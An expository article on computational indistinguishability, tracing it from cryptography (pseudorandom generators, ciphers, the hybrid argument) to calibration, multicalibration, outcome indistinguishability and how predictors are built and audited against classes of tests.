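# Indistinguishability against bounded tests: calibration, adversarial robustness and the auditing of AI

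## What does it mean for two things to be indistinguishable to a limited observer?

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient procedure can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other with more than a negligible edge over guessing. The concept comes from cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task requires. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have defined a cipher as secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing power cannot tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another. Since 2018, computer scientists have written similar definitions for predictions, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, and for image classifiers and other programs under attack. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) traces the idea back to the Turing test, which a machine passes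 if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

Whether two sources are indistinguishable depends as much on the observer's limits as on the sources themselves. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates this with a coin toss. Alice flips a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob must guess before the flip, he wins half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the outcome, but he still wins only half the time because he cannot measure that motion. Good recording equipment might help him, but only if it is connected to a computer that can solve the equations of motion before the coin lands. Whether the outcome counts as random therefore depends on what Bob knows and how much he can compute.

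### Tests and advantage

A source is any random process that yields samples: a coin, a cipher with a random key, a hospital's stream of patients. A test, which cryptographers also call a distinguisher, is a procedure that looks at a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Neither answer is good or bad by itself. What counts is whether the test outputs 1 more often on one source than on the other, and the size of that difference is the test's advantage. For a test T and sources X and Y,

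advantage of T = | Pr[T(X) = 1] − Pr[T(Y) = 1] |.

A test that sees one coin flip can distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time with an advantage of at most 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which it achieves by outputting 1 on heads. With 100 flips, the test can output 1 when it counts at least 56 heads. The biased coin reaches that threshold about 82.1% of the time and the fair coin about 13.6%, so the advantage is about 0.69. This is the best threshold because any sequence with 56 or more heads is more likely to come from the biased coin, and any sequence with fewer is more likely to come from the fair one.

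If someone picks one of the two coins at random and an observer uses a test to guess which one it is, the observer is right with probability ½ + ½ × advantage. This is 55% after one flip and about 84% after a hundred.

The largest advantage any test can reach is the statistical distance between the two sources (Barak 2005, *Computational Indistinguishability, Pseudorandom Generators*). For 100 flips of these coins, that distance is the same 0.69. A guarantee against limited observers covers only a stated class of tests and adds a tolerance, ε, which is the largest advantage it allows any test in the class. The choice of class can change whether two sources count as indistinguishable. If the class contains only tests that look at the first of the 100 flips, the two coins are indistinguishable at a tolerance of 0.1, though anyone who counts heads over all 100 flips can usually tell them apart.

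Barak's version of the definition limits tests by size. Two sources are (T, ε)-indistinguishable if every circuit of at most T logic gates has an advantage of at most ε. This gives a concrete guarantee, with two numbers that a user can check against current computers.

### Efficient tests, negligible advantage

Theorists mostly prefer a definition without particular numbers. They consider a series of sources X₁, X₂, X₃, …, where the index n might be the length of a secret key, and ask what happens as n grows. A test is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³; it may use random coin tosses. A function of n is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not, even though 1/n¹⁰ is the smaller of the two for every n from 2 to 58. Two series of sources are computationally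 indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing them.

The two parts of the definition are compatible because, as Goldreich notes, an event of negligible probability still has negligible probability after any polynomial number of attempts. An efficient attacker therefore gains no meaningful advantage by trying repeatedly.

### Pseudorandom generators and ciphers

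A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. One candidate, the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, starts from a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. At each step it squares the current value, keeps the remainder after division by N, and outputs the last bit of that remainder. With N = 77 and a starting value of 3, the remainders are 9, 4, 16, 25 and then 9 again, so the output repeats 1001 forever and is easy to distinguish from random bits. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient test that can do this, and any such test could provably be turned into an efficient way to factor N.

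A guarantee over all efficient tests differs in kind from a good record on a list of tests. Programmers have long checked random-number generators against a set of statistical tests, but Goldreich warns that a generator can pass all of them and still fail a new one, or fail in an application that nobody tried. RC4, a generator that Barak describes as widely used in wireless networks and secure web connections, turned out to have several weaknesses. The guarantee over all efficient tests covers every efficient application too. If a program behaved noticeably differently on pseudorandom bits than on random ones, then running it and checking its behavior would itself be an efficient test with a noticeable advantage.

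Equivalently, a string is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the bits before it with a success rate noticeably above one half.

An observer with unlimited computing power can distinguish any generator's output from truly random strings. A generator that turns n bits into m bits, with m greater than n, has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, while there are at least twice as many strings of length m. The observer tries every seed and outputs 1 if some seed produces the string it was given. This test outputs 1 on every string from the generator and on at most half of truly random strings, so its advantage is at least ½. If the generator doubles the length of its seed, the advantage is very nearly 1. The output can therefore pass as random only to an observer who can't carry out this search, which covers about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values for a 128-bit seed.

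Encryption was the original use of these ideas. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and holds the ciphertext still learns nothing about the message. Cryptographers now define this security with a game. The attacker names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and tries to say which it is. The scheme has indistinguishable ciphertexts if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In public-key systems, where anyone can encrypt, the encryption must be random, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

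A generator gives such a cipher directly. The sender and receiver share a short key, use it as the seed, and flip the bits of the message wherever the generator's output has a 1. If an efficient test could tell the ciphertext of some message from random bits, then flipping the test's input bits according to that message would let it tell the generator's output from random bits, which by assumption no efficient test can do. So the ciphertext of each message is within ε of random bits, and the ciphertexts of any two messages are within 2ε of each other. Most security proofs work this way, by turning a successful attack on a complicated object into a successful attack on a simpler one.

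An observer with unlimited computing power can also tell ciphertexts apart when the key is shorter than the message. With an n-bit key, a ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2ⁿ different messages, one for each key, which excludes at least half of all possible messages. An observer who tries every key can therefore find two messages whose ciphertexts she can tell apart with an advantage of at least ½. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that preventing this requires a key as long as the message, which the parties use only once.

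All of this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which is true if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that there are any, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that solutions that are quick to check are not always quick to find. A proposed seed is quick to check, so if P equaled NP, a computer could also find one quickly, and every generator would fail. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

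Particular assumptions can also weaken. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an attack, for a future quantum computer, on some of the mathematical problems behind new encryption standards. Its running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial, which is serious in the asymptotic terms of the theory. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that at the key sizes in use the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already out of reach. A result about large n may not apply to the n that people use, or vice versa.

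### What more samples can add

The definition gives the test a single sample, but real observers collect many, and the extra samples can matter a lot, as they do with the coins. The hybrid argument, a standard proof technique, shows that if no test in the class has an advantage above ε on one sample, then k independent samples give an advantage of at most kε.

The proof uses a chain of mixtures. Let H₀ be a sequence of k samples that all come from Y. Replacing the first with a sample from X gives H₁, replacing the second as well gives H₂, and so on up to Hₖ, which comes entirely from X. Suppose some test T distinguishes H₀ from Hₖ with advantage δ. Over the k steps from H₀ to Hₖ, the probability that T outputs 1 changes by δ in total, an average of δ/k per step. Neighboring mixtures differ in only one position, so an observer with a single unknown sample can pick a position at random, put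 the sample there, fill the earlier positions with fresh samples from X and the later ones with fresh samples from Y, and run T. This procedure tests one sample with advantage δ/k, which cannot exceed ε, so δ is at most kε.

The argument requires that the observer can efficiently produce fresh samples from both sources. Goldreich stresses that the result can fail otherwise. A cipher meets this condition because anyone can run the program. When one of the sources is the world itself, nobody can generate fresh samples, so the test needs a stock of recorded samples built into it.

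For the coins, the bound is loose. It allows an advantage of up to 0.3 with three flips, but the best test, which checks whether most of the flips are heads, reaches only 0.148. At 100 flips the bound is 10, which is useless because an advantage can't exceed 1. The bound is nearly exact in other cases. If one source shows a flaw in one sample out of a million and the other never does, a thousand samples raise the advantage almost exactly a thousandfold.

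### Four choices

Every definition of this type, in cryptography or outside it, settles four matters.

1. Which two worlds are under comparison. For a generator these are its output and truly random bits; for a cipher, encryptions of two different messages.
2. Which tests the class contains. It may hold all efficient algorithms, all circuits up to a certain size, or something much narrower.
3. What the tester may see. An eavesdropper may have only the ciphertext, but stronger definitions let the attacker request encryptions of other messages, or even decryptions of other ciphertexts.
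4. How much advantage to tolerate.

Cryptography and prediction differ in how large an advantage they allow a test. Cryptographers require it to be negligible because, by the hybrid argument, the advantage can grow in proportion to the number of samples, and a negligible quantity times a polynomial number is still negligible. A cipher can therefore stay in use for years. Definitions for predictions fix a tolerance ε, such as 0.01, because the evidence consists of recorded outcomes, and detecting an advantage of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² of them. That is about 10,000 records for an ε of 0.01, and no archive would be large enough for the tolerances usual in cryptography. But a fixed tolerance gives a weaker guarantee as a test looks at more cases together. With ε at 0.01, the hybrid bound for a hundred cases is 1, the largest advantage possible, so it guarantees nothing.

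The same idea applies to forecasts. In *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, Rothblum imagines a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. One world contains patients' files and their actual outcomes. The other contains the same kinds of patients, but a weighted coin decides each outcome. If the program gave a patient a 70% chance, the coin shows survival with probability 70%. The forecast is good, relative to a class of tests, if no test in the class distinguishes the two worlds with an advantage above ε. The board may see only the files and outcomes, or it may also see the program's predictions for those patients, query the program about other patients, or read its code.

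When a classifier is under attack, the limited observer is an attacker who alters an input, perhaps by changing a few pixels of a photograph, to make the classifier get it wrong. One world contains the actual classifier, and the other contains an ideal one that no such alteration can mislead. A test carries out an attack and outputs 1 if it succeeds. Attacks never succeed in the ideal world, so the test's advantage is the attack's success rate against the actual classifier. The two worlds can be indistinguishable to the attacker even if harmful alterations exist, as long as finding them takes more resources than the attacker has. In the same way, a generator's output can look random to a limited observer even though a seed that produces it exists.

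An audit of an AI system could take the same form. A developer claims that a model behaves in a certain way, and the auditor compares the model's actual behavior with that of a model for which the claim is true. The auditor then has to say which tests the audit covers, what access they had to the model, and how large a difference they would accept. The definition covers every test in the class, but an auditor usually searches the class and runs only some of them. Failing to find a test that the model fails is weaker evidence than knowing that no such test exists.

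## How is calibration a statement about tests?

A probability for a single event is hard to check because the event happens only once. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, collects examples such as a television forecaster's 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the 87% risk of breast cancer that Angelina Jolie's doctors gave her, and Barack Obama's description of the raid on Osama bin Laden as a "55/45 situation." Whether or not it rains tomorrow, the result will contradict neither the 30% forecast nor another forecaster's 60%.

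The usual answer is to read the number as a fact about a group: 87% of women with the same faulty gene develop the disease. This works when the predictor has little information about each person and sorts people into a few types. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that it fails for modern data, where a file may contain a whole genome or years of purchases. Each person is then the only one of their type, and a group of one has no useful frequency. One can instead suppose that Nature, the unknown process behind the outcomes, gives each case x its own probability p\*(x) of having outcome 1. This makes individual probabilities well defined, but nobody ever observes them. Outcomes alone don't even reveal whether p\*(x) is ever strictly between 0 and 1, since a fully determined world could produce the same records.

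An auditor can compare the real records with outcomes simulated from the predictions, as the medical board in Rothblum's example does. Let p(x) be the prediction for case x and y the real outcome, 0 or 1. The simulated outcome y′ is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise.

### Calibration and its error

Suppose a test receives only a prediction and an outcome, either as the pair (p(x), y) or as the pair (p(x), y′). Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when these two pairs have the same distribution.

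Both worlds contain the same cases, so each prediction v turns up equally often in both. Among the cases with prediction v, the simulated outcome is 1 with probability v, because that is how the coin is weighted. The two distributions therefore match if and only if, for every v, the real outcome is also 1 in a fraction v of the cases with prediction v, which is the definition of calibration. Two calibrated forecasters can say 60% and 30% for the same day because the days on which the first says 60% are a different set from the days on which the second says 30%.

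Few predictors are perfectly calibrated, so practitioners measure how far they miss. Write r(v) for the fraction of cases with prediction v that have outcome 1. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap:

ECE = Σᵥ Pr[p(x) = v] · | r(v) − v |.

To see what this has to do with tests, take any function b that gives each prediction a weight between −1 and 1, and consider

E[ b(p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ] = Σᵥ Pr[p(x) = v] · b(v) · (r(v) − v).

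Over all functions b bounded by 1, E[b(p(x))(y − p(x))] is largest when b(v) is 1 wherever outcomes are more frequent than predicted and −1 wherever they are less frequent. Each value v then contributes Pr[p(x) = v] · |r(v) − v|, and these terms sum to the ECE, so the ECE is the maximum.

Each test corresponds to such a function. For a test T, let b(v) = T(v, 1) − T(v, 0). This is 1 if, at prediction v, the test outputs 1 only for outcome 1; it is −1 if the test outputs 1 only for outcome 0; and it is 0 if the outcome makes no difference. At prediction v, outcome 1 is more common in the real world than in the simulated one by r(v) − v, and each such extra outcome changes the test's output by b(v). Hence

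Pr[T(p(x), y) = 1] − Pr[T(p(x), y′) = 1] = E[ b(p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ],

and the ECE is the advantage of the best possible test that sees predictions and outcomes.

An overconfident forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and a 70% chance on the other half, but it rains on 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. The ECE is 0.1. The best test outputs 1 when it rains on a 30% day or stays dry on a 70% day. It outputs 1 on 40% of real days and 30% of simulated ones, so its advantage is also 0.1.

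### Why the weights should be smooth

The ECE allows every bounded function b, including functions that jump, and this makes it unstable. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. A predictor that says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions change to 0.49 for the first case and 0.51 for the second, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.49, even though both predictions have moved toward the truth, because cases with prediction 0.49 never have outcome 1 and cases with prediction 0.51 always do. With predictions of 0.499999 and 0.500001, the ECE is 0.499999. The function b that attains these values is −1 below 0.5 and 1 above.

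A common remedy is to sort predictions into equal buckets and round each one to the middle of its bucket, but the result then depends on the number of buckets. With 11 buckets, 0.49 and 0.51 fall into the same bucket and round to 0.5, and the measured error is 0. With 10 buckets, they round to 0.45 and 0.55, and the error is 0.45.

Smooth calibration error instead limits how quickly the weights can change with the prediction. It is the largest value of E[b(p(x))(y − p(x))] over functions b that are bounded by 1 and for which b(v) and b(w) differ by at most |v − w|. In the example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the error is ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. In general, if predictions move by d on average, the smooth error changes by at most 2d, with up to d from the change in the gaps y − p(x) and up to d from the change in the weights.

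This narrows the class of tests by excluding those that react to differences in the predictions that nobody cares about. Cryptography instead limits the tests' computing time, whereas the tests excluded here can be trivial to run.

Kakade and Foster introduced the measure in 2008 under the name "weak calibration," as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) notes. It is also justified because it approximates the distance from the predictions to those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. That distance depends on which cases the predictions were made for, and an auditor who sees only pairs of predictions and outcomes cannot tell which cases those were. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, restate the known result that the smooth error is within a factor of 2 of the smallest distance consistent with the pairs.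 The true distance may be larger, but it is at most four times the square root of that smallest distance. A smooth error of 0.0001 therefore limits the true distance to about 0.06. Because the tests are restricted, a smoothly calibrated predictor can still badly mislead some people who act on its predictions.

### Calibration within groups

A predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated, but it can be nearly useless. Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, and outcome 1 occurs in 80% of A and 20% of B. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is right on average, so the ECE is 0, but the prediction is off by 0.3 for each group.

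*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how calibration over a group can hide discrimination within it. Suppose a lender puts little effort into predicting repayment in a disadvantaged community and gives every member the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated over the community as a whole, but the lender turns away the members who would have repaid. Checking calibration over a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, won't reveal the problem.

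Checking every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. It would also be an unfair test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then produces a group that did better than predicted. Either the learning algorithm missed something or the members of the group were lucky. They instead judge the predictor on exactly the groups that a stated class of computations can identify from the data, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees. The groups may overlap, and they need not involve any sensitive attribute.

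An example with forecasts for ten winter days in two cities, made a year ahead, illustrates the role of luck. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain for every day in the first city and 20% for every day in the second. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could still complain that her city's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's were given only 20%. But nobody could have picked out those sunny days a year ahead. Comparing worlds leads to the same conclusion, because if a coin with an 80% chance of rain decided the first city's weather, the city would on average have just as many sunny days with 80% forecasts.

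This approach leads to two definitions. Both refer to a collection of groups and a permitted error α.

**Multiaccuracy** requires predictions to be right on average within each group. For every group S in the collection,

| Pr[y = 1 | x ∈ S] − E[p(x) | x ∈ S] | ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the violation on S. In the example it is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3 for A and also 0.3 for B.

**Multicalibration** requires predictions to be calibrated within each group. For every group S and every prediction v,

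| Pr[y = 1 | x ∈ S and p(x) = v] − v | ≤ α.

The definition exempts values of v that are too rare within S to check with a small data set. Together, the exempt values cover at most a fraction α of S.

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it lets errors within a group cancel. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which everyone's true probability is 0.5, but the predictor arbitrarily assigns 1 to about half of each group and 0 to the rest. Each group's average prediction is then about right, even though the predictor assigns probability 0 or 1 to outcomes that are coin flips. Multicalibration rules out this predictor because only half of the people assigned a 1 have outcome 1.

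Both definitions measure error as a fraction of the people concerned, whatever their share of the population. If each slice of a group (the members with one particular prediction) counted only in proportion to its share of the population, a predictor could meet the definition without being accurate by assigning people at random to 1/α different values. Each slice would then hold at most about a fraction α of the population, so no error within it could count for more than α.

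### From groups to tests and back

Outcome indistinguishability, or OI, drops the groups and speaks only of tests. In the definition by Dwork and colleagues, a predictor satisfies OI for a class of tests with tolerance ε if every test T in the class has

| Pr[T(x, y) = 1] − Pr[T(x, y′) = 1] | ≤ ε.

In outcome indistinguishability (OI), the test receives the case x and its outcome, and in stronger versions also the prediction p(x) or more. Dwork and colleagues prove that OI matches multiaccuracy when tests receive only the case and the outcome, and multicalibration when they also receive the prediction. The proof translates each condition into the other.

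To turn a group S into a test, output 1 if the case is in S and the outcome is 1. In the real world this happens with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times the actual rate in S, and in the simulated world with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times the average prediction in S. Subtracting gives

advantage = Pr[x ∈ S] × violation on S.

To turn a test T into groups, let S₁ contain the cases for which T outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and let S₀ contain those for which it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. Splitting the test's advantage according to the outcome gives

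advantage of T ≤ Pr[x ∈ S₁] × violation on S₁ + Pr[x ∈ S₀] × violation on S₀.

In the example with groups A and B, the test "in A and outcome 1" outputs 1 on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of real samples and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.15, which is the size of A times the violation, 0.5 × 0.3. A better test also uses B, outputting 1 for outcome 1 in A and for outcome 0 in B. It outputs 1 on 80% of real samples and 50% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.30. Here S₁ is A and S₀ is B, and the advantage equals the bound, 0.15 + 0.15. Tests that use only predictions and outcomes cannot detect the fault, because these have the same joint distribution in real and simulated samples. Replacing the predictions with 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B removes the advantage of every test that uses only the group, the prediction and the outcome.

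A fixed tolerance allows larger errors on smaller groups. If A were 1% of the population and the predictor were still wrong about it by 0.3, the test for A would have an advantage of 0.003, and the predictor would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. To guarantee multiaccuracy with error α, the tolerance must be at most α times the share of the smallest group. Conversely, multiaccuracy with error ε/2 on the groups S₀ and S₁ of every test guarantees OI with tolerance ε. Deciding whether a case belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test, so efficient tests correspond to groups that are efficient to recognize.

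For multicalibration, the same argument applies to the slices of each group. Because these slices can be small, the conversion requires a smaller tolerance. If the predictor rounds its outputs to m values and every group has at least a share γ of the population, OI with tolerance α²γ/m is enough for multicalibration with error α. With ten values, groups of at least 10% and an α of 0.1, that tolerance is 0.0001. The reverse conversion loses only a factor of four, since multicalibration with error ε/4 on suitable groups gives OI with tolerance ε.

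Newer work often uses weights instead of groups, as the definition of ECE does. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, define multiaccuracy through functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1, and require E[c(x)(y − p(x))] to be close to 0 for each c. Setting c(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0) turns any test into such a function without loss. As they note, multiaccuracy in this form is the computational indistinguishability of complexity theory. Researchers in that field built multiaccurate predictors in 2009, years before fairness researchers named them. The definitions in this section then differ only in what the weight on y − p(x) may depend on.

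| Guarantee | What the test sees besides the outcome | Permitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small ECE | The prediction | Any function of the prediction, bounded by 1 |
| Small smooth calibration error | The prediction | Only functions that change slowly |
| Multiaccuracy | The case | Functions of the case from a stated class |
| Multicalibration | The case and the prediction | Functions of both from a stated class |

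The last two rows can differ widely. For the predictor that outputs 0 or 1 for coin flips, a test that receives the predictions can check whether the prediction equals the outcome. The two are always equal in the simulated world and equal half the time in the real one, so the test has an advantage of 0.5. A test that does not receive the predictions would have to compute the predictor's arbitrary rule to make the same check.

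### Passing every test and being wrong

A predictor can satisfy OI and still be far from Nature's probabilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which nothing is random. Half of all cases are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0. If the halves are easy to tell apart, a good predictor should separate them. But if no efficient procedure can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing, a predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone passes every efficient test. This could happen if, for instance, the outcome is a bit that a cipher computes from the patient's file with a secret key.

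The reason is that any test that caught it could be used to predict the outcomes. Suppose a test T has advantage δ. Given a case x, run T on it twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0, and let c(x) be the difference between the results. Guess outcome 1 if c(x) is 1, guess outcome 0 if c(x) is −1, and toss a coin if c(x) is 0. The guess is right with probability

½ + E[ c(x) · (p\*(x) − ½) ],

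and the second term is the advantage of T, up to its sign. If the sign is negative, reverse the guesses. So the procedure is right with probability ½ + δ. If no efficient procedure succeeds with probability above ½ + ε, no efficient test has an advantage above ε. Seeing the predictions doesn't help, since they are all 0.5.

Yet this predictor is off by 0.5 in every case. Its average squared error, (y − 0.5)², is 0.25, which does not reveal the problem either. Gopalan and Hu point out that squared error is the sum of the predictor's distance from p\* and the randomness in the outcomes themselves, and the data show only the total. The 0.25 is all randomness if the outcomes come from fair coins, in which case the predictor is perfect, and all the predictor's error if they come from the cipher. An observer who cannot break the cipher cannot tell these cases apart.

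Dwork and colleagues show that a stronger requirement, that the predictions themselves be indistinguishable from Nature's probabilities p\*, is too demanding. In a world without randomness, one simple test is enough to enforce it. Given an outcome and a probability, the test outputs 0 with a chance equal to the gap between them, and otherwise 1. With the true probabilities the gap is always 0, so the test always outputs 1, but with predictions of 0.5 it outputs 1 only half the time. Any predictor that passes must be close to p\* on average, which may be impossible with the available data or computing power. An auditor also couldn't run the comparison, because it needs samples of p\*, which nobody has.

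The predictor's success therefore depends on the tests and on the information in the files. Someone who holds the key could predict every outcome, and so perhaps could someone with an easily obtained measurement that the files omit. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding such information to the files when it turns up, extending the tests, and then correcting the predictor. Dawid reaches a similar position without assuming any limits on computation. If individual probabilities are required to agree with frequencies in suitable groups, they are essentially unique, but only relative to a specified body of information, and they are usually impossible to compute.

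### Outcomes beyond yes or no

With two possible outcomes, a single number describes the whole distribution, which is why all the tests above reduce to weights on y − p(x). With more than two, the average doesn't determine the distribution. Suppose a model predicts that patients will live five more years on average. This is correct if all of them live exactly five years, and also if half live one year and half live nine. A test based on whether a patient lived more than eight years distinguishes the two cases, so a model that gets only the average right can fail it.

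*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends OI to outcomes with many possible values or a continuous range. It gives several definitions, because a predictor may specify the full distribution of each person's outcome or only some statistics of it, such as the mean and variance. OI and multicalibration remain equivalent in a sense, but the relationship is more subtle than for yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (2026) describes another approach, which replaces the outcome y with a list of quantities, such as y and y². A test that depends on y in a complicated way can then become a weighted sum of the entries, and the problem becomes multicalibration in more dimensions.

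This can be difficult when there are many dimensions. A distribution over ℓ-bit outcomes takes 2^ℓ − 1 numbers to describe. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) uses a version of multicalibration in which the predictor divides all cases into pieces and gives every case in a piece the same distribution. The bound on the number of pieces grows like (1/ε)^(2^ℓ − 1). Ignoring constants, at an ε of 0.1 the bound is 10 pieces for a yes-or-no outcome and 10 million for an outcome with eight possible values.

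## How is a predictor built that passes every test, and what does it cost?

A test that a predictor fails shows how to correct the predictor. If the test outputs 1 more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones, then some predictions are too low where outcome 1 makes the test output 1, or too high where outcome 0 does. Raising the low predictions or lowering the high ones shrinks the difference. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that alternates between auditing a predictor and correcting it. The algorithm ends with a predictor that passes, whatever the class of tests and however complicated Nature is.

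### The audit-and-correct loop

1. Start by predicting p(x) = 0.5 for every case.
2. Search the class for a test T with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop and output p.
3. Let Δ be the advantage of T with its sign, so that Δ is positive if T outputs 1 more often on real outcomes. Let c(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0), which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Change each prediction from p(x) to p(x) + Δ · c(x), replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Go back to step 2.

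Some tests also receive the prediction. The auditor runs those with the current value of p(x), and nothing else in the loop changes.

When the loop stops, the predictor passes every test in the class, so it only remains to prove that it does stop. Let D be the mean squared distance to Nature's probabilities, E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²]. The signed advantage of T is Δ = E[c(x)(p\*(x) − p(x))], by the same calculation that linked tests to weights in the last section. After the shift, the distance is

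E[(p\* − p − Δc)²] = D − 2Δ · E[c(p\* − p)] + Δ² · E[c²] = D − 2Δ² + Δ² · E[c²] ≤ D − Δ²,

because c² is never more than 1. Replacing a value outside the range with 0 or 1 can only bring it closer to p\*, which lies between them. Each correction therefore cuts D by at least ε². At the start D is at most 0.25, since 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the truth, and D can't fall below 0. The loop makes at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 at an ε of 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.01. Dwork and colleagues shift by Δ/2 instead of Δ, which guarantees a drop of only ¾ε² and raises the limit by a third.

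Nobody observes p\*, so nobody can measure D, but the loop uses only advantages, which an auditor can estimate from records. The loop can also stop while D is far from 0. In the world where a cipher computes the outcomes, a search that cannot break the cipher finds no test that a prediction of 0.5 fails, so the loop stops immediately and D stays at 0.25.

In the example from the last section, groups A and B are each half the population, and outcome 1 occurs in 80% of A and 20% of B. Suppose the class contains only the tests "in A and outcome 1" and "in B and outcome 1," and ε is 0.1. Every prediction starts at 0.5, so the test for A has an advantage of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the first correction raises A's predictions to 0.65. The test for B has an advantage of −0.15, and the second correction lowers B's predictions to 0.35. Both advantages are now 0.075 in size, which is below ε,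 so the loop stops. D has fallen from 0.09 to 0.0225, but the predictions are still off by 0.15 in each group. If ε is 0.01 instead, each correction still halves the gap in one group, and the loop stops after eight rounds with predictions of about 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B.

With a richer class of tests, the construction can finish in fewer rounds. The test that outputs 1 for outcome 1 in A and for outcome 0 in B has an advantage of 0.3 at the start, and a single correction moves the predictions to the true rates, 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. D falls by 0.09, which equals Δ², so no general argument could guarantee a drop of more than Δ² per round.

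The finished predictor is a program that runs the tests its earlier versions failed and adds up the corrections. Its size is at most about 1/ε² times that of the largest test, no matter how complicated Nature is. It can be far larger if the tests may query the predictor or read its code.

### Why the search is the hard step

An auditor can try every test on a short list, but classes of tests quickly become too large for that. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) ways to define a group by requiring some attributes, excluding others and ignoring the rest. The number of records needed to judge all these groups at once grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is about 110, but the time needed to try them one by one grows in proportion to the number itself.

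In the first round, every prediction is 0.5. As the last section showed, a test with advantage δ against such a predictor gives a way to guess outcomes correctly with probability ½ + δ. Searching for a test that the predictor fails is therefore the familiar learning problem of finding a rule in the class that predicts outcomes better than a coin toss. In later rounds the auditor's task is the same, except that some records count for more than others.

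Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning. It is agnostic because the learner assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, and there may be no rule in the class that fits them well. It is weak because, if some rule in the class beats a coin toss by α, the learner only has to return one that beats it by some smaller amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding a violated group requires agnostic learning, which Dwork and colleagues call "notoriously hard." Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that anyone who can learn a class agnostically can also learn a predictor that is multicalibrated for it.

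The meaning of a failed search therefore depends on the search method. If the learner provably finds something whenever a test with an advantage above ε exists, its failure proves that there is no such test. But if a neural network trained to predict the errors y − p(x) learns nothing, we know only that this network, trained this way, found no pattern.

In the cipher example, a short, fast program can have the secret key written into it. By checking whether each outcome matches the cipher's bit, it can distinguish real outcomes from ones drawn from the constant prediction 0.5, with an advantage of ½. The class of all short programs contains this one, so the predictor fails the definition for that class, but an auditor who cannot break the cipher will never find the test.

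### How many records multicalibration needs

Each round of the loop also needs records, and about log|A|/ε² of them are enough to estimate the advantages of all |A| tests in a class. After a correction, the predictor depends on those records, so reusing them is no longer a fair check. The simplest remedy is to use a fresh batch for every round, which brings the total to about log|A|/ε⁴, or 1.4 billion records for a million tests at an ε of 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the number of records needed by using methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single record can influence the result.

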